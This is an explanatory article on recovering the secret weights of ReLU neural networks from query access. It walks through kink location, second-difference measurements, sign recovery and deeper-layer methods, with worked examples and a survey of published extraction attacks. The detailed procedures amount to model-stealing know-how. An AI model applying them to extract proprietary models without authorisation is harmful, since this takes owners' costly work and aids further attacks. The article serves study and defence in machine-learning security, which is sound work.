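# Recovering the weights of ReLU networks by locating kinks with queries

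## What is being recovered, and with what access?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, its weights and biases. Training sets these constants, often at great expense, and the network's owner may keep them secret while letting other people send inputs and receive outputs. Recovering the weights means working out the constants from these inputs and outputs. For networks built from ReLUs, a very common component, this can be done geometrically. The network's function bends sharply at inputs where an internal unit switches on or off, and anyone who can query the network can search for these bends. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, and Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, turned this into algorithms for networks with several hidden layers.

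Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, trace the problem to 1991, when Baum described an algorithm that could learn networks of up to four neurons from chosen inputs and their labels. A few years later, Fefferman proved that the complete input-output behaviour of a network with a smooth, S-shaped activation determines its architecture and weights, apart from some unavoidable ambiguities. His proof gave no practical way to compute the architecture and weights.

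### The network as a formula

A fully connected network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Call the input x and set h₀ = x. Hidden layer i computes

zᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, and then hᵢ = ReLU(zᵢ).

After r hidden layers, the network outputs f(x) = Aᵣ₊₁hᵣ + bᵣ₊₁. Each Aᵢ is a matrix of weights and each bᵢ is a list of biases. The activation ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) acts on each entry separately, keeping positive values and replacing negative ones with zero.

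Each row of Aᵢ holds one neuron's incoming weights, the matching entry of bᵢ is its bias, and the matching column of Aᵢ₊₁ holds its outgoing weights. The neuron's entry in zᵢ is its pre-activation. A neuron is active when its pre-activation is positive and inactive when it is negative.

Papers abbreviate an architecture by listing the widths of its layers. A 784-128-1 network takes 784 numbers, has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and returns a single number. The 784 inputs are the pixels of a 28 × 28 greyscale image, the format used in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The first matrix alone holds 784 × 128 = 100,352 weights.

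### Kinks, boundaries and linear regions

Take a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(2x − 2) + 3·ReLU(4 − x).

The first neuron has incoming weight 2 and bias −2, so its pre-activation is zero at x = 1 and positive for x > 1. The second has incoming weight −1 and bias 4, so its pre-activation is zero at x = 4 and positive for x < 4. The outgoing weights are 1 and 3.

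| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | f(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < 1 | inactive | active | 12 − 3x | −3 |
| 1 < x < 4 | active | active | 10 − x | −1 |
| x > 4 | active | inactive | 2x − 2 | 2 |

The graph consists of three straight pieces, and the intervals they cover are called linear regions. The inputs 1 and 4 are critical points, meaning that one neuron's pre-activation is zero there. The abrupt change of slope at each critical point is a kink. Someone who does not know the formula can still measure the slope at two inputs. If the slopes differ, a kink lies between them, and repeatedly halving the interval narrows down its location.

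The slope rises by 2 at the first kink and by 3 at the second. Each increase equals the absolute value of the neuron's incoming weight times its outgoing weight (2 × 1 and 1 × 3), so the measurement gives only the product of the two. It also doesn't determine on which side of x = 4 the second neuron is active, since a term 3·ReLU(x − 4) would change the slope by the same amount.

The same reasoning carries over to any number of inputs and layers. Fix the on-off state of every neuron. Each ReLU then either passes its value or replaces it with zero, which amounts to multiplying by a diagonal matrix Dᵢ of ones and zeros:

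f(x) = Aᵣ₊₁DᵣAᵣ ⋯ D₁A₁x + constant.

As long as no neuron changes state, the network computes an affine function (a linear function plus a constant). A linear region is a connected set of inputs on which no neuron changes state. The network as a whole is therefore continuous and piecewise linear, with a different slope in each region.

With many inputs, the critical points of a neuron form a surface called the neuron boundary. For a first-layer neuron with incoming weights w and bias b, the boundary is the hyperplane w·x + b = 0, a flat surface with one dimension less than the input space. Since w is perpendicular to this hyperplane, finding the hyperplane's orientation gives w up to a scalar factor. Boundaries of deeper neurons are bent. Rolnick and Körding prove that, for all but a negligible set of networks, such a boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an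 earlier layer. Their proof assumes that neighbouring regions always have different affine functions, which can fail. For instance, if every neuron in some later layer is inactive, an earlier neuron can switch state without changing the output, so the critical point produces no kink.

### The task and the usual assumptions

The attacker, as the literature usually calls whoever is doing this, chooses an input, reads the output, uses it to choose the next input, and at the end returns estimates of all the matrices and biases. The cost has two parts, the number of queries and the amount of computation. Four assumptions about access recur from the 2020 paper by Carlini and colleagues to Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*:

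- the attacker knows the architecture;
- the attacker may submit any real-valued input, including ones that resemble no natural image;
- the network returns its full numerical output;
- the network computes in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic.

These assumptions are not equally demanding. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, treat the recovery of unknown layer widths in fully connected networks as a settled problem, so the first assumption is mostly a convenience. The 64-bit arithmetic matters more. An attacker estimates a slope by subtracting the outputs at two nearby inputs, and when the outputs are nearly equal, rounding destroys much of the difference. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, say the existing query attacks do not apply to the 16-bit image networks they study because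 the attacks rely on high-precision arithmetic and target small or simple architectures. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov thought their only fundamental condition was that the activation is piecewise linear. A smooth activation has no kinks and calls for other methods.

Attacks differ in the third assumption, which is what a query returns. A classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and usually converts the logits into probabilities. A service can return all the logits, all the probabilities, the top few, the best label with its probability, or the label alone. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sets out these five levels, and research on weight recovery has concentrated on the two extremes. In the raw-output setting, each query returns the full numerical output, from which the attacker can compute slopes.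 In the hard-label setting, it returns only the predicted class, so one answer from a ten-class network carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. Losing the slopes is worse than losing the bits, because the label is the same on both sides of a typical critical point and the attacker can't detect the kink there.

### Two changes that no query can detect

Even unlimited queries in the raw-output setting cannot determine a unique set of weights. The next layer receives a weighted sum over a hidden layer's neurons, so reordering those neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves f unchanged. A layer of 128 neurons has more than 10²¹⁵ such orderings.

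The other change is a rescaling. A neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights a contributes a·ReLU(w·h + b) to the next layer, where h is the list of values entering its own layer. Multiply w and b by some c > 0 and divide a by c. Because max(cz, 0) = c·max(z, 0) for positive c, the new contribution is

(a/c)·ReLU(c(w·h + b)) = (a/c)·c·ReLU(w·h + b) = a·ReLU(w·h + b).

In the one-input example, 3·ReLU(4 − x) and ReLU(12 − 3x) are the same function, which is why the kink yielded only a product. A negative factor c cannot be moved inside the ReLU in this way. With z = 2 and c = −1, ReLU(cz) = ReLU(−2) = 0, whereas c·ReLU(z) = −ReLU(2) = −2. The size of the unknown factor can therefore be set by convention, but its sign must be found separately.

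Recovery can thus succeed only up to reordering and positive rescaling of the neurons. Before comparing recovered weights with true ones, experimenters match up the neurons and scale each weight vector to a standard length. Some networks have further ambiguities. Hard labels add more in the output layer, because adding the same quantity to every class's score, or multiplying all the scores by one positive number, changes no label (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026, *Extraction meets Distillation*).

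### Functional equivalence and imitation

Given these ambiguities, the sensible target is a network that computes the same function. Two networks are functionally equivalent, in the strict sense, if their outputs agree on every input. Finite-precision arithmetic rules that out in practice, and the check would be hard anyway: Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks agree everywhere is NP-hard even for someone who has both sets of weights. The 2020 paper by Carlini and colleagues therefore adds two tolerances. Networks f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S of inputs if

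Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ for x drawn from S.

ε is the permitted error, and δ is the share of inputs on which the error may exceed ε. For a 784-128-1 network trained on MNIST, they reached an ε of about 10⁻⁸ at δ = 10⁻⁹. Their S was the cube of all inputs with entries between 0 and 1. Nearly all of these look like static rather than digits, so the test is much broader than agreement on real images. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues divide the error by f(x), which makes ε a relative error, so figures under the two definitions are not directly comparable.

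A more familiar way to copy a network is to collect its outputs on many inputs and train a second network to reproduce them. The copy can be a useful substitute, but it does not reliably compute the same function. When Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier of clothing images, the copies agreed with the original on about 93.4% of test images. Using the same random initial weights and data order raised agreement only to 93.7%, because graphics processors introduce small variations. On uniformly random inputs, copies trained with different randomness agreed with the original 60.2% of the time.

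Closely fitting a network's outputs doesn't guarantee recovering its weights. Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, queried a network of 512 hidden neurons (with a smooth activation) on 60,000 digit images and trained wider networks on its outputs. The training error fell to about 10⁻⁴, but the average cosine distance between true and reconstructed weight vectors, which is 0 for vectors pointing the same way, was 0.715. When they tripled the number of queries by adding copies of the images with all-positive or all-negative noise, the distance dropped to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. Training can therefore recover the weights if the queries vary each neuron's pre-activation enough. Kink-based methods search for the points where that pre-activation crosses zero.

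### Who wants the weights

Security researchers consider two kinds of attacker, whose motives Jagielski and colleagues call theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants the network without paying for the data and the training. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants the copy for another purpose, such as finding inputs that fool the original or working out whether a given person's record was in the training data, both of which are easier with the weights.

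Cryptographers took up the problem because ReLU networks resemble block ciphers. A block cipher alternates linear mixing steps, which involve a secret key, with fixed nonlinear steps that are public. A ReLU network alternates secret affine layers with a public activation function. Recovering weights from chosen inputs therefore looks like a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the attacker picks messages, sees their encryptions and tries to deduce the key. Ciphers took decades to harden against such attacks, and nobody designs networks to resist them, so Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov argued that it would be surprising if networks did. They also listed where the analogy fails. Learning less than the key can count as breaking a cipher, but model extraction aims to recover the actual parameters. Unlike a cipher, a network maps many inputs to few outputs. Networks also use rounded real numbers,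 while ciphers use exact finite arithmetic, and this difference causes the most trouble in practice.

Qaiss and colleagues make the last point about a related problem, recovering weights from a device's power consumption. In noise-free simulations, they needed fewer than ten power recordings to extract the key of AES, a standard cipher, but 200,000 were not enough to extract even a working approximation of ResNet-18, a common image network. They attribute this to the rounding and to data becoming less varied as it moves through a network, whereas a cipher scrambles it further. Their evidence comes from power recordings, but rounding and deep layers that are hard to exercise also hinder attacks by query.

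Secure inference lets a server apply its model to a user's data while cryptography hides the data from the server and the model from the user. This guarantee does not cover what the predictions themselves reveal, and according to Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, work on secure inference often implicitly assumes that this leak is small. If the weights can be computed from the outputs, a user can recover the model even when the protocol is flawless. *Gecko* (2026), a recent design, explicitly aims only to prevent exposure beyond what ordinary queries already allow. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests accepting only authenticated data from approved sources as a possible remedy, since this would prevent attackers from freely choosing inputs.

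Neuroscientists face a similar problem with far worse access, since they have to infer a circuit's connections from recordings of only some of its neurons. *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* (Wakhloo and Mizera, 2026) derives the strength of a direct connection between two cells from fast correlations in their firing, and tests this on recordings of 200 neurons in a simulated network of 1,000. The method relies on passive observation and doesn't involve kinks. Stimulating the circuit is the nearest thing to a query. *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements* (Simeon, 2026) finds in simulated circuits that stimulation makes the connections easier to identify but disrupts the circuit's own dynamics, a drawback that querying a computer program does not have.

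Someone can also have a network's weights without knowing what the network does. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that the weights and elementary operations of a trained image classifier describe it completely, yet researchers who have both still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. They found the short program that trains such a network much easier to understand than the millions of weights it produces, but weight recovery yields only the weights.

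## How do kinks give away a single hidden layer?

In a network with one hidden layer, every neuron boundary is a flat hyperplane and every kink lies on one of them. An attacker can therefore find a critical point of each neuron, measure the kink there to get the neuron's weights up to a factor, settle the sign of that factor, and solve for the output layer. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand:

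f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) − 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 1.

Call the neurons A and B. A has incoming weights (1, 2), bias −2 and outgoing weight 2. B has incoming weights (1, −1), bias 1 and outgoing weight −3. The attacker knows that there are two hidden neurons and can query f, but knows none of these numbers.

### Searching along a line

The attacker picks a starting input u and a direction v, and queries only inputs of the form u + tv, where t is a single number. On this line, a neuron with weights w and bias b has the pre-activation

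(w·u + b) + t(w·v),

which is a straight-line function of t. It is zero exactly once, unless w·v = 0, in which case the line runs parallel to the neuron's boundary. A search for hyperplanes in 784 dimensions has become a search for bends in the graph of a one-variable function, with at most one bend per neuron.

On the line x₂ = 0, the example looks like this:

| Inputs | f(t, 0) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
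| t < −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 < t < 2 | −3t − 2 | −3 |
| t > 2 | −t − 6 | −1 |

The attacker can now find the kinks by halving, as with a single input. Two queries a small distance ε apart give the slope at t, as (f(t + ε) − f(t))/ε. Each step halves the interval and keeps a half whose slopes at the two ends differ. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) used this search in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. After finding one kink, they restart just to the right of it to find the next. Starting from [−4, 4], twenty halvings locate a kink to within 0.00001. Each halving adds only one binary digit of precision, so high precision takes many queries.

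Bisection can also miss kinks altogether. The function ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its slope is 0 at both ends of any interval that contains the whole ramp. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, compare the complete affine function at each point, intercept as well as slope, and this detects the ramp. It does not help with an example from Chen, Klivans and Meka, in *Efficiently Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks From Queries*:

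ReLU(t − a) + ReLU(t − a − δ) − ReLU(2t − 2a − δ).

This function is zero everywhere except on an interval of length δ, where it rises to δ/2 and falls back to zero. Unless a query lands inside this bump, the attacker sees only zeros, so finding the bump takes on the order of 1/δ queries.

The bump depends on a coincidence among the weights. When several neurons switch between two inputs, the gradient changes by the sum of their incoming weight vectors, each multiplied by plus or minus its neuron's outgoing weight. In the bump, these contributions are 1, 1 and −2, which add up to zero. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, this sum cannot be zero, and the slope along a randomly chosen line will almost surely differ between the two inputs. Milli and colleagues therefore assumed independence. The assumption is mild when a layer has far fewer neurons than inputs, as in the small image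 networks of the early experiments, but it cannot hold when a hidden layer is wider than its input.

### A faster test

Jagielski and colleagues replaced most of the halving with a calculation. Suppose that the interval [t₁, t₂] contains exactly one kink. The graph then consists of two straight pieces, and extending them from the two ends locates the kink where they meet. With outputs y₁, y₂ and slopes m₁, m₂ at the ends, the lines meet at

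t* = t₁ + (y₂ − y₁ − m₂(t₂ − t₁)) / (m₁ − m₂),

at the height ŷ = y₁ + m₁(t* − t₁). The attacker queries the network at t* and accepts the point if the true output agrees with ŷ up to rounding. If it disagrees, the interval holds more than one kink, and the attacker splits it. The whole test takes five queries, two for each slope and one for the check. Jagielski and colleagues obtained more than 20 bits of precision this way.

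In the example, the attacker needs to run it three times:

| Interval | Left end: output, slope | Right end: output, slope | Lines meet at | True output there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−4, 4] | 1, 0 | −10, −1 | t = −7, height 1 | 1 | outside the interval, so split |
| [−4, 0] | 1, 0 | −2, −3 | t = −1, height 1 | 1 | kink at −1 |
| [0, 4] | −2, −3 | −10, −1 | t = 2, height −8 | −8 | kink at 2 |

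For the interval [−4, 4], the true output at −7 matches the prediction even though no neuron switches there. The error is detectable only because −7 lies outside the interval. The pseudocode in the paper by Jagielski and colleagues compares the outputs but doesn't check the point's position, so an implementation should add that check.

The improved test can still fail on a wider interval. On [−10, 4], the end slopes and the two extended lines are the same as before, but the point where the lines cross, −7, is now inside the interval. The test therefore reports a kink at −7 and misses the real ones at −1 and 2.

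A short calculation shows when this happens. Let an interval contain two kinks, at p and q, where the slope changes by c and d. The extended lines meet at

(cp + dq)/(c + d).

If both kinks bend the graph the same way, c and d have the same sign and the meeting point lies between p and q. The graph follows its middle piece there, so the outputs disagree and the attacker splits the interval. If the kinks bend the graph in opposite ways, the meeting point lies beyond p or q, on one of the end pieces, so the outputs agree. In the example, c = −3 at −1 and d = 2 at 2, so the meeting point is (3 + 4)/(−1) = −7. The test fails whenever an interval's only kinks are two that bend in opposite ways and the interval includes their meeting point.

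Carlini and colleagues, who adopted the test in 2020, call this kind of failure pathological and say it does not occur in practice. The calculation suggests it is less unusual than that, at least where kinks are sparse along a line. It does little damage, though, because the attacker next measures the bend at each accepted point and finds none at −7. The attacker discards the false point but still has to find the two missed kinks by another search.

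### Why one line is rarely enough

In principle, a single line crosses every first-layer boundary that is not parallel to it, so an attacker who follows it far enough will find every neuron's kink. Milli and colleagues calculated how far is far enough for networks without biases. When u and v have independent, normally distributed entries, the probability that a given neuron's kink lies beyond |t| = l is at most 2/(πl). With 128 neurons, an attacker who searches out to l = 128² = 16,384 in both directions has at most about a 0.5% chance of missing any kink.

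The kinks must also be far enough apart for the attacker to distinguish them. Milli and colleagues bound the probability that two kinks lie within ε of each other by 3^(4/3)·(ε/c)^(2/3), where c is small when the two weight vectors are nearly parallel. Two almost identical neurons therefore switch at almost the same place on most lines, and the attacker may mistake them for one.

Very long lines also cause a numerical problem. The network's output generally grows in proportion to t, and a 64-bit floating-point number holds only about 16 significant digits, so larger outputs leave fewer digits for small differences. Shorter segments avoid this but miss neurons. In the example, the segment from 0 to 4 meets only A. No segment of the line x₁ = x₂ meets B, because x₁ − x₂ + 1 equals 1 everywhere on the line.

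The attacker therefore searches many lines and inevitably finds some neurons more than once. If each search found one of 128 neurons with equal probability, the attacker would need about 695 critical points on average to have at least one for every neuron. Carlini and colleagues use this argument to recommend collecting many more than N log N critical points for N neurons. With two or more points per neuron, the attacker can also check that they yield the same weights. This check matters in deeper networks, where the same search also finds kinks from later layers.

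Some neurons are harder to find than others. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, point out that some may almost never switch, so a limited number of queries finds no critical point for them. In their trained networks, they found neurons that were always inactive, but none that were always active. Missing either kind does little harm to the copy, because an always-inactive neuron contributes nothing and the next layer can absorb an always-active one. Rarely active neurons cause more trouble. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, found that networks trained on MNIST take longer to recover than networks trained on random data, and attribute this to such neurons.

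### From a critical point to the weights

Let x* be a critical point of one neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a. The attacker chooses a direction d and a step h small enough that no other neuron switches, and computes the second difference

f(x* + hd) − 2f(x*) + f(x* − hd).

Every other neuron contributes an affine function near x*, and the second difference of an affine function is zero. The chosen neuron has pre-activation 0 at x*, and h(w·d) and −h(w·d) at the two neighbouring inputs. One of these is positive and passes through the ReLU, while the other becomes zero. The second difference is therefore

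a·h·|w·d|.

Along the j-th input axis, this measurement equals a·h·|wⱼ|. Dividing it by the measurement along the first axis cancels a and h, leaving |wⱼ|/|w₁|.

The absolute values hide whether wⱼ and w₁ have the same sign. To find out, the attacker measures once more, moving both inputs together by h. The result is a·h·|w₁ + wⱼ|, which equals the sum of the two separate measurements if the weights have the same sign and is smaller if they have opposite signs, because the weights then partly or wholly cancel.

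| Critical point | Along x₁ | Along x₂ | Along both | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2h | 4h | 6h | (1, 2) |
| (−1, 0) | −3h | −3h | 0 | (1, −1) |

At (2, 0), the ratio is 1:2, and 2h + 4h = 6h shows that the signs are equal. At (−1, 0), the ratio is 1:1, and the complete cancellation shows that the signs are opposite. Here h must be less than 1, because A has pre-activation −3 and moving both inputs by h raises it by 3h. A larger step would activate A and spoil the measurement.

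Each neuron's pre-activation is zero at its critical point, so we can solve for its bias. For A, 1·2 + 2·0 + b = 0 gives b = −2. For B, 1·(−1) + (−1)·0 + b = 0 gives b = 1.

Since |w·d| cannot be negative, the sign of the second difference is the sign of the outgoing weight. The graph bends upwards at A's kink because A's outgoing weight is 2, and downwards at B's kink because B's outgoing weight is −3. Daniely and Granot also use this test. But the formula is the same for w and −w, so the attacker cannot tell from the bend on which side of the kink the neuron is active.

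With 784 inputs, the procedure takes 4 × 784 − 1 = 3,135 queries per neuron: one at x*, two for each axis and two for each of the 783 combined directions. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) gives the same formula, 4d − 1 queries for d inputs, for networks with a related activation. For 128 neurons, the total is about 401,000 queries, plus those used to search for critical points.

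Carlini and colleagues first describe a version that measures the full gradient on each side of the kink and subtracts one from the other. This gives all the entries of w at once, with their relative signs, so no combined directions are needed. They replace it with the second difference for numerical reasons. The gradient version needs two step sizes, one to move clear of the kink and a much smaller one to measure slopes without crossing back. The second difference uses a single step, which can be orders of magnitude larger and so reduces rounding error.

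### Choosing the side and solving for the output

The unknown side is worth only one bit per neuron, but getting it wrong ruins the copy. For every number z,

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z,

because one of the two terms is always zero. Suppose the attacker records A with weights (−1, −2) and bias 2. Writing z for A's true pre-activation, the copy computes 2·ReLU(−z), which equals 2·ReLU(z) − 2z. It has every kink in the right place and of the right size, yet its output is wrong by 2z = 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 4 in absolute value. At the origin it returns 2, while the real network returns −2. The error grows without limit away from A's boundary, and no choice of output weights can remove it.

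To settle the sign, the attacker moves the input so that only one neuron's pre-activation changes. For A, this means finding a direction v with

v₁ + 2v₂ = 1 and v₁ − v₂ = 0,

where the equations use the signatures of A and B. The solution is v = (1/3, 1/3). At A's critical point (2, 0), the network returns −8. Adding v changes the output to −6, and subtracting v leaves it at −8. A is therefore active on the side towards which v points, and the signature (1, 2) has the right sign. If the output had changed only when subtracting v, the attacker would multiply A's weights and bias by −1.

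For B, the direction is (2/3, −1/3). From (−1, 0), where the output is 1, adding it gives −2 and subtracting it gives 1, so the sign of (1, −1) is also right. B's activation lowers the output. *Lecture 19* (Ozer and Yun, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course, describes a sign test that checks only whether the output is positive. The test implicitly assumes a positive outgoing weight, so it can give the wrong sign for a neuron like B. Comparing the output with its value at the critical point works whether the outgoing weight is positive or negative.

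To change one pre-activation while holding the others fixed, the attacker solves one linear equation per neuron. A solution always exists when the weight vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many inputs as neurons. Wider layers and layers deeper in a network need other sign tests. For a single hidden layer of any width, Daniely and Granot avoid having to find the signs by allowing the copy an extra affine term. Each wrong sign causes an affine error, and the sum of these errors is also affine, so one term can correct them all. The copy then computes the right function, although the attacker doesn't learn on which side of its kink each neuron is active.

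Once the signs are known, the attacker can compute both hidden neurons' outputs for any input. Only the outgoing weights a and b and the output constant c remain, and queries already made are enough to find them:

- At (−1, 0), both neurons output 0 and f = 1, so c = 1.
- At (2, 0), A outputs 0, B outputs 3 and f = −8, so 3b + 1 = −8 and b = −3.
- At (4, 0), A outputs 2, B outputs 5 and f = −10, so 2a − 15 + 1 = −10 and a = 2.

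This is the original formula. It matches exactly because both neurons have a first weight of 1, the scale chosen for the signatures. Otherwise it would match only up to positive rescaling. For larger networks, the attacker solves the corresponding equations by least squares, which averages out small errors. Jagielski and colleagues reuse their critical points for this step, so it needs no further queries.

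### From supplied gradients to plain outputs

Milli and colleagues considered services that explain their predictions. Image classifiers are commonly explained with a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the output. The basic version is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. An attacker who receives gradients can skip most of the measurements above, because subtracting the gradients on the two sides of a kink gives the neuron's whole weight vector times its outgoing weight, up to sign.

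For h hidden neurons, the algorithm needs on the order of h log h queries, regardless of the number of inputs. This is close to the minimum, because a network with d inputs has dh + h unknown numbers and a single gradient reveals about d of them.

The method finds all the signs together. Each neuron enters the equations twice, as ReLU(z) and as ReLU(−z), with an unknown coefficient for each version. Querying h suitable inputs from one linear region, together with their negatives, gives 2h equations for the 2h coefficients. In the solution, the version with the wrong sign has coefficient 0 and the right one has 1 or −1. The proof assumes that the network has no biases and that its weight vectors are linearly independent. An appendix shows how to replace each gradient with d finite differences, which raises the total to the order of dh log h ordinary queries.

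This was a theoretical result. The paper's experiments instead train a copy to match the network's gradients. For a convolutional network on MNIST, 10 gradient queries were enough to train a copy with 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. This shows how much a gradient reveals, but the copies imitate the network without reproducing its weights.

Jagielski and colleagues built the first working version that relies on outputs alone. They added biases, second differences and the faster kink test, and reduced the number of queries to the order of dh. Since the network has about dh unknown weights, no method can reduce the number of queries further by more than a constant factor. They tested it on networks with 16 to 512 hidden neurons. For MNIST networks of up to 50,000 weights, the copy and the original predicted the same class for all 10,000 test images, and with 100,000 weights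 they agreed on 99.98%. The first-layer weights were correct to 23 bits on average.

A few large errors don't show up in the averages. About one gradient estimate in 10,000 was badly wrong, which for a 784-128 layer means around ten bad weights. A bad weight also makes the neuron's bias wrong, because the attacker computes the bias from the weights and the critical point. The wrong bias shifts the neuron's boundary for every input, even for images in which the affected pixel is blank. In the worst case Jagielski and colleagues report, a copy with 128 hidden neurons agreed with the original on only 80% of inputs. They raised agreement to 99.75% by keeping the recovered first-layer weights and retraining the biases and the output layer.

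Carlini and colleagues remove these errors with a refinement step. They compute many points on a neuron's estimated boundary and search a short segment through each point for the true kink. Computing the points needs no queries, because the attacker already has an estimate of the layer. For A, one such point might be (4, −1). Every true kink x satisfies w·x + b = 0, and enough of these equations determine w and b up to scale.

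The refinement works because the attacker can locate a kink much more precisely than they can measure a slope. Some searches hit another neuron's boundary and return a false point. To make false points rarer, the attacker keeps the segments so short that about half the searches find nothing, then solves the equations with a method that tolerates outliers. The relative error in a layer's weights falls from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or better.

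The comparison with the earlier attack covers two networks with one hidden layer. The worst-case error in the table is the largest difference between the outputs of the copy and the original over the tested domain, or an upper bound on that difference.

| Network | Attack | Queries | Worst-case error | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | Jagielski and colleagues | 2¹⁸·² (about 300,000) | 2⁴·⁵ (about 23) | 0.31 |
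| 784-32-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 2¹⁹·² (about 600,000) | 2⁻²⁷·⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁹) | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 784-128-1 | Jagielski and colleagues | 2²⁰·² (about 1.2 million) | 2⁵·¹ (about 34) | 0.29 |
| 784-128-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 2²¹·⁵ (about 3 million) | 2⁻²⁴·⁷ (about 4 × 10⁻⁸) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

An error of 34 is compatible with 99.98% agreement on test images, because the worst-case input may look nothing like a digit. The newer attack used two to two and a half times as many queries on these networks, so the hundredfold saving that Carlini and colleagues claim does not apply here. The extra queries improve precision. For the larger network, the attack made about 30 queries per weight and finished in under an hour.

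Carlini and colleagues say they trained that network on MNIST, but Foerster and colleagues state that all the 2020 tests used networks trained on random data. If Foerster and colleagues are right, the 2020 timings may be optimistic for networks trained on real images, which have more neurons that rarely switch. This would not affect the MNIST results of Jagielski and colleagues.

Later researchers have kept the basic procedure. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* describes the first hidden layer as usually easy to extract. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) still begins by locating critical points and comparing finite differences on either side of each one.

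## How are the weights of deeper layers recovered?

When a network has several hidden layers, a search along a line finds kinks from all of them, so the attacker has to work out which layer each kink comes from. They also have to recover the weights of neurons whose inputs they can change only through the earlier layers. Rolnick and Körding solved both problems by studying how neuron boundaries bend. Carlini and colleagues replaced most of this geometric analysis with systems of linear equations, which require far fewer queries.

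### What a bend looks like

First-layer boundaries are flat, but a later neuron's boundary changes direction wherever an earlier neuron switches, because the formula for its pre-activation changes there. Take a second-layer neuron with the pre-activation

z = ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂) − 1.

The two first-layer neurons have the pre-activations x₁ and x₂, so their boundaries are the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. (The network also needs other second-layer neurons, left out here, for these two lines to show up as kinks everywhere.)

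| Inputs | z | Boundary of z | Direction of its normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 | segment from (0, ½) to (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0 | x₁ − 1 | vertical line down from (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0 | 2x₂ − 1 | horizontal line left from (0, ½) | (0, 1) |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | −1 | none | none |

The normal is a vector perpendicular to the boundary. The boundary of z is a path of three straight pieces that bends at (1, 0) and (0, ½), where it crosses the first-layer boundaries.

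The order of the layers follows from Rolnick and Körding's first theorem, that a neuron's boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. If only one of two boundaries bends where they cross, its neuron is in the later layer. If neither bends, the two neurons are in the same layer. Both can bend only if a third boundary happens to pass through the same point.

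The proof assumes that an earlier neuron changes the network's slope whenever it switches. This change must pass through the layer that contains z, so it must alter the slopes of the values entering that layer. The slope of z is a weighted sum of those slopes, so it changes too, barring a coincidence among the weights.

### From a bend to a weight

The size of a bend depends on the weight between the two neurons. Suppose the attacker already knows the first layer and has found the directions of the normals in the table. They do not know the normals' lengths, so they pick one to set the scale, say (1, 2) in the region where both inputs are positive. After the boundary crosses x₂ = 0, its normal is c·(1, 0) for some unknown c. Only the second first-layer neuron has switched, so the two normals differ by that neuron's weight times its gradient, (0, 1):

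(1, 2) − c·(1, 0) = w·(0, 1).

The first coordinate gives c = 1 and the second gives w = 2. At the other bend, where the boundary crosses x₁ = 0, the equation is

(1, 2) − c·(0, 1) = w·(1, 0),

which gives c = 2 and w = 1. The neuron's weights are therefore 1 and 2, and because z is zero at (1, 0), its bias is −1. With a different starting length, all three numbers would change by the same factor. The factor c carries the scale across each bend, so the attacker can compare weights from bends that lie far apart.

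The calculation works even if the attacker has the wrong sign for the first-layer neuron. An attacker who believes that the second neuron is active for x₂ < 0 gives it the gradient (0, −1) and subtracts the normals in the opposite order. Both sides of the equation change sign, and w is still 2. Rolnick and Körding can therefore leave a layer's signs undetermined until they have recovered the next layer.

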